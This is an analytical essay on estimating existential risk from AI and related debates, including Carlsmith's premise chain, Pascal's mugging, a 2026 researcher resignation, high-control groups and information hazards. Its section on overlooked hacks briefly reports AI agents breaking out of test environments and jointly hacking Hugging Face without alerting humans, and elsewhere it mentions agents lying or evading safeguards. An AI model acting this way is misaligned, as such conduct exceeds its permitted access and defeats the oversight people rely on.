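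P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate. A failed safety argument leaves people roughly where they were before they heard it, so this probability should be close to the risk they would have assumed then. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. The formula therefore can't establish the size of a neglected risk, but it does show which assumption a very low estimate depends on.

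A separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But two arguments that rely on the same theory can easily fail together, so treating them as independent would be another case of double counting.

The same formula lowers alarming estimates. Suppose an argument, if sound, implies a 50% risk, but is only 10% likely to be sound, and the risk is otherwise 0.1%. Then

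(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.001 × 0.9) = 5.09%.

Someone who thinks the argument is 1% likely to be sound should put the risk at about 0.6%. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones, though their paper focuses on the low ones.

### Arguments with many steps

Speculative arguments usually need several things to be true at once. If an argument has six steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is

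0.8⁶ = 26%.

A person can find every step convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this method to the fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true.

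| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
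| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. For his original estimate, he had tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He warned that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about the subject. The table is more useful for locating disagreements than for its final figure. For example, a reader who gives the third premise 10% instead of 40% and accepts everything else will arrive at 1.3%.

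Several biases can make such a chain understate a risk. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the total falls as they add premises. Splitting each of the six 80% premises into two, and giving each new premise 80% as well, lowers the total from 26% to 7%, although the risk is the same. Carlsmith repeated his exercise with only three premises and still got about 5%, but he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

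People may also fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where control of AI is hard, so that each of six steps has a 95% chance, or one where it is easy, so that each has a 65% chance. Averaged over the two worlds, every step looks 80% likely, and multiplying those averages gives 26%. The correct answer is

(0.5 × 0.95⁶) + (0.5 × 0.65⁶) = 41%,

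because each step that comes true is further evidence that control is hard.

A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. A catastrophe could come from a power-seeking AI system that lacked one of the abilities in the first premise, or that somebody deployed by accident. Carlsmith therefore regarded 5% as a lower bound and thought he might add a percentage point or two. The chain supplies only the first half of Ord and colleagues' formula. Adding one or two points amounts to assuming a 1–2% risk of such a catastrophe if at least one premise is false. Someone who thought that risk was 10% would get a total of nearly 15%.

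These are good reasons to check a low product, but they don't justify abandoning the method. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a person who forecasts the conclusion directly may overlook them. Carlsmith makes this point in his own defence.

Very wide uncertainty about each step also makes it hard to know how to average the results. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the best estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1.6% and argued that ordinary means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%. The ordinary mean is 13%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product, is 5%. That person should use 13% when deciding on a precaution, because there is an even chance of facing the 25% risk. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling different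 people's opinions, since it stops one very high answer from dominating. Commenters disagreed over which average was appropriate, and one thought Bates was far too confident in the choice.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The threshold for action, C/L, shrinks as the stakes grow, and a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging shows where this can lead when the stakes are enormous. A stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises in return to use magical powers to save a vast number of lives. The passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the promise is true. If the stranger promises to save 1,000 trillion people, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average. The stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the passer-by's doubt, unless the passer-by's credence falls as the promise grows. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it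 lets tiny chances of vast stakes dominate in this way.

Some arguments for longtermism have the same form. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad described a well-known calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people are alive on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ human lives. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives on average.

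Concern about extinction doesn't always depend on such figures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair reply if one accepts those probabilities, but a funder also needs to know how much a project would change them. A project that lowers the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, which may make it worth funding even without counting anyone in the distant future. The charge of fanaticism applies when a project looks worthwhile only because someone has multiplied a tiny effect by 10¹⁶.

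One response is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. This deals with Pascal's mugger, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how people divide the risk up. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and each of 1,000 laboratories has a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing a catastrophic virus. A regulator who applies the cut-off to each laboratory separately will ignore them all, although together they carry a risk of about one in 10,000 per year.

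Another is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter, which philosophers call bounded utility. Suppose saving n lives has the value

B × (1 − e^(−n/B)),

with B set at 10 billion. Saving a million people is then worth almost exactly a million lives, but no number of people can be worth more than 10 billion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number is worth at most a hundredth of a life, so the passer-by can keep his wallet. The cost appears near the ceiling. Someone with these values would rather save 100 billion people for certain than take a 99.99% chance of saving a trillion times as many. The limit itself is also hard to justify, and a high enough limit would let many of the original problems return.

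A perhaps more natural response is to find the stranger's claim less believable as he names larger numbers, but this makes some true claims almost impossible to believe. Suppose the prior probability (the credence someone has before seeing the evidence) of being able to save N people is never above 1/N. Naming a larger number then gains the stranger nothing, but the prior for saving 10¹⁶ people is at most one in 10¹⁶. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million, which would settle most scientific questions, would raise this only to one in 10 billion. The rule also requires more confidence in it than anyone can have. If there is a 1% chance that the rule is mistaken, then by the argument-failure formula a person keeps about 1% of the credence they would have had without the rule, and the stranger can make up the difference by naming a number 100 times as large.

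Finally, a person can accept the conclusion and always choose the option with the highest expected value. This keeps the theory simple and consistent, but a well-supported project will then lose to almost any speculative one that might affect enough people. The problem is less serious when the tiny chances of benefit and harm cancel. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, and reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A funder considering a real project seldom has such symmetry and would have to decide, on almost no evidence, whether the project is slightly more likely to help or to harm.

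All four responses have problems. Thorstad worries about fanaticism but knows of no alternative decision theory he likes, so he disputes the numbers instead.

### Are the stakes and the risks inflated?

According to Thorstad, longtermists often estimate the future population by multiplying the number of people a region could support by how long humans could live there. This method was reasonable when populations grew until they ran short of food. Today people in richer countries tend to have fewer children, and fertility in the United States is about 1.6 children per woman, below the roughly two needed to keep a population steady.

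The usual reply is that even a small chance of an enormous population will dominate the average. Thorstad answers that longtermists can't make this reply to every objection. Suppose they allow a one-in-100-million chance that the population will be enormous, and a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will become safe enough to last that long. Together these concessions shrink the value of their projects by a factor of 10¹⁷, which is more than the advantage of 10¹⁰ or 10¹⁵ he says longtermists claim over projects such as malaria prevention. But he multiplies the two probabilities as though they were independent, and they may not be, because people who settled many planets would be more numerous and harder to wipe out in a single disaster.

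Thorstad also thinks that Bostrom's millionth of 1% only sounds small. A billion years is 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, the average risk r must satisfy

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸,

so r can be at most about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk above one in 10. A project that achieved Bostrom's supposedly tiny improvement from that starting point would have to make humanity tens of thousands of times safer, and keep it that way.

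High risk reduces the value of prevention for a related reason. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same chance r of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four if r is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If r is 1%, it raises the expected number from 99 to 100. In this model, making the present century safe is always worth one extra century, whatever the value of r, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

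Longtermists can escape this result if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be far safer, which is known as the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad estimates that the risk would have to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within 10 or 20 centuries and stay there. He finds this hard to believe if advancing technology is to blame for the present danger, because technology will presumably keep advancing. One common answer is that a safely built superintelligent AI could protect humanity from later threats. Thorstad does not discuss this answer in detail because he has found no academic paper that defends it, and the longest defense he knows of is a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

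Thorstad's standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Two journals had rejected his own paper criticizing arguments about power-seeking AI. One editor worried that publishing a critique might lend the subject legitimacy. If editors turn away even critics, the absence of journal articles is weak evidence that no good argument exists. This situation closely resembles the reputation trap that Price described, although Thorstad shares the editor's low opinion of the field.

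Thorstad also doubts the probabilities. He models a forecast as a mix of a signal from the truth, random noise and the forecaster's bias, and thinks the signal is very weak for distant events. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.1% and hears a forecast of 10%. If the signal deserves only a tenth of the weight, they should move a tenth of the way on the log-odds scale, to about 0.16%. Thorstad thinks people will move much further, so he prefers not to publish such forecasts. The calculation depends on the initial 0.1%, though, and he concedes that his whole disagreement with effective altruists is about priors. Pressed for a figure, he would put existential risk this century a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's estimate of one in six, or roughly one in 600. If that were the risk of extinction, it would still mean about 13 million deaths on average among people now alive.

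Thorstad has a stronger argument against "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, found that each was unlikely to kill everyone, and then shifted more of their concern to threats that are harder to study. Pierson and Gibert reply that any serious risk must now lie where nobody can check. Thorstad agrees, but only for someone who has independent evidence that the total risk is high. Suppose a researcher gives five hazards a 2% chance each, for a total of about 10%, and then rules out four of them. The total should fall to 2%, because ruling out four hazards is no reason to raise the estimate for the fifth. If the same style of reasoning produced all five estimates, the remaining 2% may need to come down too.

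The interviewers also mention predictions that would have sounded absurd in 1750, such as travel to the Moon and the eradication of smallpox. Thorstad accepts that implausible things happen, but he doubts that anyone could have picked out the true predictions from the thousands of false ones, and he thinks money spent on a wrong guess is taken from people who need food and medicine now. Effective altruists warned about pandemics before COVID-19, but he gives them limited credit because they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity. COVID-19 neither confirmed nor refuted that more extreme claim, since a world that faces a small chance of a much worse pandemic will usually get a milder one.

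### Should governments use the numbers?

Private donors can act on a guess if they wish, but governments can impose the consequences on others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgement and record. Insurers can use past accidents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. We have no comparable evidence or theory for human extinction caused by AI. Counting deaths from present systems wouldn't provide it because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, people are worried about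 future technology.

That leaves judgement, and experts' judgements vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median was 3% for the AI experts as a whole and 0.38% for superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions.

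A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in 100, and by less than one percentage point. Their average scores are so close that an observer would need about 100 million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

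Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, and should reject restrictions on AI development. The first recommendation follows from their argument much more clearly than the second. They add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but that claim has no track record behind it either. A reader's comment beneath the essay similarly objects that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the danger, and it gives more weight to the harm of a false alarm than to the harm of a missed warning.

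An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus also replied to them, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. According to a summary, the post argues that explicit probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of near-term progress, but it doesn't solve the problem of very rare events.

Even a reliable probability of extinction might not help a government decide on a policy. The government needs to compare the risk with and without the policy, and a single figure doesn't allow this. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observes that the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity could be close to zero precisely because people would try to deflect it. A low probability therefore wouldn't show that preparation is unnecessary.

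The unreliability also matters more for some decisions than for others. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts from the same 2022 tournament to model whether society should speed up science if doing so would also bring forward engineered pandemics. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, faster science was worthwhile as long as the new dangers added less than about 0.15% a year to mortality, and the forecasts of both the experts and the superforecasters were well below that. Once Clancy included extinction, the choice between the two groups mattered a great deal, because the experts' figures implied an annual risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of the model, anyone who accepted the experts' figures and valued the future at more than 100 years of present welfare would not want to speed up science. Those who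 accepted the superforecasters' figures would need to value the future far more highly to agree. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy for their position. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because its rules must work for people who are biased or have something to gain. Scientists therefore reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but they can agree on it despite starting from different priors. She suspects that if governments relaxed the demand for scientific support, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

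Her objection is that this caution may take too long. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Researchers have much less time with AI. In 2025 the research organisation METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools slightly slowed experienced programmers. When METR tried to study the tools available later that year, some programmers dropped out or changed the work they submitted because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI.

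Arrhenius is a somewhat flattering example, because people remember him for being right. A fair test of early speculation would also count the warnings that didn't come true, and Cotra doesn't attempt one. But her proposal doesn't require governments to trust speculation. She thinks scientists could still agree on enough to support serious technical standards, because AI's rapid progress also produces evidence quickly. Companies have already built AI agents and connected them to the internet, and researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. Such evidence bears most directly on the middle of a chain like Carlsmith's, where systems seek power in ways their makers didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence on whether the damage would grow until humans permanently lost control, a step to which Carlsmith gave 40%.

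## What happens when alarm spreads to the public and to vulnerable members?

Until September 2026, estimates like Carlsmith's circulated mainly among researchers, forecasters and policy advisers. Then, within a day, one resignation exposed a vast audience to the claim that AI might kill everyone.

### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years training large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report on his resignation, he had moved to Anthropic that year because it had a better reputation for safety. He now accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

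Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private.

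Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026).

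Amodei and other chief executives then called for slower AI development. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown and argued for light regulation. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes President Trump and his advisers as overwhelmingly in favour of faster development, although parts of his political base distrust the companies.

Coxon gave up a job and Hubinger embarrassed his employer, so their statements are good evidence that some insiders are sincere. Someone who had dismissed the warnings as marketing had good reason to change their mind about the insiders. The statements are much weaker evidence that the danger is real, because Hubinger's figure is a personal probability estimate and he works in a field that attracts worried people.

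The figure also shifted as people repeated it. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", but paddo summarized the risk as over 10% "this decade". If a 10% risk is spread evenly, that small slip in wording raises the implied annual risk from about 1% over ten years to about 2.5% over the four or so years left before 2031.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five days later, paddo put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI received. One person can account for several views, but the audience was still very large.

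### Why this story and not the hacks?

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, groups of AI agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without alerting any human. These were real events that investigators could examine, but they received far less attention than Coxon did.

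Some critics who reject the argument for extinction explain the alarm in fairly ordinary terms. People read about hacking every day, and these attacks did no known harm to the public. Many people express concern about AI when pollsters ask, but only about half a percent of Gallup's respondents name AI, or technology in general, as the most important issue. Extinction is much easier to care about. The safety community was anxious, and frustrated that the hacks had passed almost unnoticed. When a newsworthy event came, members of that community rushed to talk to journalists and mostly agreed with one another. Outsiders suspected a coordinated campaign, but the critics think a shared mood was enough to explain the community's response.

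An earlier event supports this explanation. According to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek report, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed a statement in July about the possible need to buy time. Although they were senior people raising the concern two months before Coxon, there was no comparable reaction. Coxon's case also involved a personal sacrifice and a quarrel with a famous company, which journalists could report as a story.

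Others see the September alarm as an overdue warning. If Coxon is right that executives spoke more mildly in public than in private, then the earlier calm was misleading. In their view, each person's silence had made it easier for others to stay silent, until one resignation broke the pattern. Hubinger's quick reply fits this account well, but it also fits the critics' account, because a community can be primed to amplify a warning and also have been holding one back. The underlying disagreement is about how likely extinction is, and the two sides can't settle that by looking at the size of the audience.

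In *The contagion of fear*, the engineer Cantrill (2026) worries about what happens after such an alarm. As a student, he and some friends ran into a computer lab and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading. People screamed and pulled out cables, and some lost their work. When the pranksters confessed, some of their victims didn't believe them. Cantrill argues that experts' fear spreads faster than evidence, and that the number of frightened experts then begins to look like evidence. He thinks Coxon probably caught the fear from other people.

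The public faces the same double-counting problem here as the newcomer who hears two estimates based on the same facts. The comparison with the prank is unfair to Coxon in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus. Cantrill's demand for extraordinary evidence is also hard to apply to an event that can happen only once. It works better as a rule for how confident a speaker should sound than for whether to speak. But he is right that an alarm is difficult to withdraw. If Hubinger lowered his estimate to 1% next year, the correction would be very unlikely to get 169 million views.

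### Distress and high-control groups

*Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) uses the term "existential mood" for a public mood that depends on how people answer questions such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how soon it could come. In the 1850s physicists realised from the second law of thermodynamics that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, and Bertrand Russell was still lamenting the idea in 1903. That prospect was remote, and nobody could prevent it. Many people who fear AI think the disaster could come within years and that a small number of people might stop it, which makes it much harder for them to justify taking an evening off.

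Insider.gr reports that Coxon's colleagues called the present period "crunchtime" and "endgame". Observers of the safety community thought its anxiety was worse in 2026 than at any earlier time. Years before, Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, frightened some readers of a rationalist forum. These are anecdotes. Showing that the beliefs cause unusual distress would require measuring distress among AI researchers and comparing it with distress among, for instance, climate scientists or emergency doctors.

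The best-known account of the more extreme cases is a 2025 essay by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups in or around the rationalist community that had developed very strange beliefs. Some did little harm, but others left former members badly distressed. One of the groups was Leverage Research, a non-profit whose staff spent long hours examining one another's minds with improvised psychological techniques.

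Brennan traces part of the problem to the community's founding essays, which implied that people could learn to think much better and then help save the world. Newcomers who took this seriously often found a fairly ordinary group of people who liked to argue. Some were then drawn to anyone who claimed to have the real method. Groups that lived and worked together, with few outside contacts, could gradually become extreme before anyone objected.

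Brennan knows the people and the ideas well, and talked to former members. But a study of groups that went wrong can't show how many isolated, intense groups turned out fine, or whether rationalists form more bad ones than churches, political movements or start-ups do.

### The Zizians

The most notorious of these groups is the Zizians, outsiders' name for the associates of Ziz LaSota. LaSota had been part of the rationalist community in California before turning against its main organisations. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Authorities call LaSota the group's apparent leader.

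News reports link the group to six deaths, but not all were murders by its members. Two of the dead were members, and a border agent shot one of them. The table follows The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* and shows the legal cases as of February 2026, when seven people with ties to the group were in jail and none had been tried.

| Deaths | Allegation | Legal position |
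|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, in California in 2022 | Prosecutors charged two other members over an attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, during which Borhanian died | Trial repeatedly postponed; one defendant's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, in Pennsylvania in December 2022 | Police call their daughter Michelle, a member, a person of interest | No charges over the deaths; she denies any role |
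| Curtis Lind, in California in January 2025 | Prosecutors charged another member with killing him | Awaiting trial |
| Border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in Vermont in January 2025 | Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of opening fire on agents at a traffic stop; an agent shot Bauckholt | Youngblut pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

The Vermont case was still at the pretrial stage that September. Keays reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) that the judge was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence and set another hearing for 23 November. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the stop. Officers had said they pulled the car over because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. According to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the defence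 claims that agents had already confirmed the visa was valid when they decided to use force and detain the pair on suspicion of "alien smuggling".

LaSota faces a separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive. She will represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

### Can belief in doom lead to violence?

A belief that the world is about to end could weaken someone's ordinary restraints in roughly three steps. First, the person reasons that if AI might kill eight billion people, an act that lowers the chance by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, so almost any crime seems minor by comparison. The person then withdraws from friends who don't share the belief, and so loses the people most likely to find a mistake in this reasoning. Finally, a leader explains what the threat requires. No event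 can show that the leader is wrong, and the leader accuses anyone who hesitates of failing to understand the stakes.

This arithmetic leaves out the possibility that a violent act could just as easily make things worse, by discrediting everyone who shares the concern or by driving AI projects into secrecy. Suppose the act has a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average gain falls from 8,000 lives to 16. If the percentages are reversed, the average becomes a loss of 16 lives, not counting the act's victims. Nobody can predict the effects of a crime precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

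The Zizian cases fit the later steps better than the first one. When police arrested LaSota and two others in Maryland in 2025, they were living in box trucks at the end of a dirt road, and the authorities describe a leader. But the six people died in violence that involved a landlord, a couple's home and a traffic stop, not in attacks on AI companies or researchers. A housing dispute, family conflict, mental illness, fear of the police or the group's other convictions might explain as much as any belief about AI. Trials may provide better evidence about motive.

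An attack in April 2026 is more clearly connected to alarm about AI. Someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written online about existential risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto listing other executives' home addresses. If the allegations are true, the choice of target suggests that the stakes mattered to him. But Transformer doesn't mention a leader or a closed group. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at Altman's house.

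These cases are far too few to estimate a rate. If violent groups appear in a community at random and exactly one has been seen, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that period runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range.

Most people who believe the warnings do nothing violent. Hubinger kept working, Coxon resigned, and between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched in San Francisco that March to stop the AI race. Belief in imminent doom is much older than AI. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader prophesied an apocalypse, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end in 1844 and attacked nobody. Belief in imminent doom seems dangerous mainly when combined with other things, most plausibly isolation and an unchallenged leader.

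### Rules that hold whatever the stakes

After the attack on Altman's home, the campaign group PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Many people would reject violence on moral grounds alone. A firm rule against violence also makes sense for someone who cares only about consequences, because people judge badly when they think everything is at stake. Suppose that violence is justified on one occasion in 10,000, and that a careful person recognises that occasion but also wrongly approves of violence on 1% of the others. That person will approve of violence wrongly about 100 times for every time they approve of it rightly.

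The objection that 100 wrongful killings matter little compared with saving eight billion people depends on the doubtful assumption that the killings leave the larger risk unchanged. It also relies on the person's own estimate of the stakes, and the rule exists because such estimates may be wrong. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to rationalists in 2008. Because humans are so good at persuading themselves that a selfish or violent act serves the common good, he wrote, they should distrust that conclusion even when they can't find the flaw. The rule would offer no protection here if it allowed exceptions for high enough stakes, because people who fear extinction will always think the stakes are high enough.

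It is less clear that announcing such a rule prevents attacks. The man accused of the attack on Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, and a group can't control everyone who joins a chat. The rule may do more good by making members more willing to challenge or report someone who starts to talk about violence. It is also needed outside the safety movement. People who followed AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, according to Transformer, while many social media users who didn't follow it closely cheered.

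The case of Sam Bankman-Fried supports a rule against deceit. He had funded many existential-risk projects, and in 2023 a jury found him guilty of fraud. People dispute how far his beliefs about doing good contributed to his crimes, but the damage to the people he funded is clear. The same rule forbids exaggerating a threat to make governments act, as well as the soothing public language that Coxon attributed to executives. Hubinger's statement met this standard well, because he gave a number, said it was his own, and admitted that his employer lacked a plan.

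Brennan advises keeping friends, work and interests outside the group. Experiments give this some indirect support. Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when one other person in the room answered correctly, and a friend with no stake in a group's beliefs can be that person. The evidence from the groups themselves is harder to interpret, because a controlling leader will usually cut members off from their friends. Isolation may therefore be a symptom of control as well as a cause. Even so, following the advice has little downside, and a person with another job and somewhere else to live can leave more easily.

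Slower decisions should also help, though nobody seems to have tested this in these communities. The closest evidence comes from American laws that make people wait a few days for a handgun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that such laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%, presumably because the delay gave some angry people time to calm down.

Somebody who is thinking of giving away their savings, leaving a degree or breaking with their family can take a month to discuss it with people who disagree. A good argument for doing it will still be good in a month. They have time to wait even if they expect a catastrophe within years. If the risk is 10% over a decade and spread evenly, the risk in any single month is only about 0.08%, and one person's choice will rarely change even that.

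## When should a worrying idea be kept quiet?

A researcher who holds back an idea can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it's published, because nobody can make other people forget it. This creates an awkward choice for those who study catastrophes. Other people can check their reasoning only by seeing it, but some of that reasoning could help a malicious reader do harm.

### True information that can do harm

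Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* for a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread. He listed more than 20 types, from film spoilers to weapon designs. The most important here are data hazards, where specific details create the risk; idea hazards, where a general idea is enough; and attention hazards, where the risk comes from drawing attention to information that is already public.

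Suppose a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach. The time and address are a data hazard, because seeing them would spoil the surprise. A player who mentions only that teams sometimes throw parties for their coaches creates an idea hazard, because a suspicious coach may work out the rest. If the booking has been in the club's public calendar for weeks, a player who asks the coach whether he has looked at Friday's entry creates an attention hazard, because he shows the coach where to look even though he reveals nothing new.

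Each type of hazard needs a different precaution. A researcher can handle a data hazard by publishing everything except the details. That doesn't work for an idea hazard, because a capable reader can work out the details. Attention hazards are especially awkward for people who study threats. As Bostrom points out, someone who wants to cause harm has countless methods to choose from, and a field that publicly ranks society's worst weaknesses makes the choice easier.

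Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than keep the information secret, because knowledge usually brings much more benefit than harm. People can also decide not to look for a dangerous fact. Where the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, they can publish more. His catalogue includes a hazard that silence makes worse, the risk that able researchers avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks. This resembles the reputation trap that Price later described.

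### Twenty people who all mean well

Even people who agree that some ideas should stay private will disagree about which ones. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this disagreement alone can make a group publish too much. Suppose 20 researchers independently have the same idea, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is

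1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

More generally, if N people each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that someone makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it doesn't require anyone to be selfish or careless. Each of the 20 researchers judges correctly 95% of the time, but the idea still probably gets out, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

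The chance p that a person misjudges a harmful idea as worth publishing depends on how harmful the idea is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person estimates the value of publishing with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it is positive, and the chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20. If the true value is −2, the chance falls to 2.3% for each person and 37% for the group of 20. The unilateralist's curse is therefore strongest for ideas that are only somewhat harmful, because they are the easiest to misjudge.

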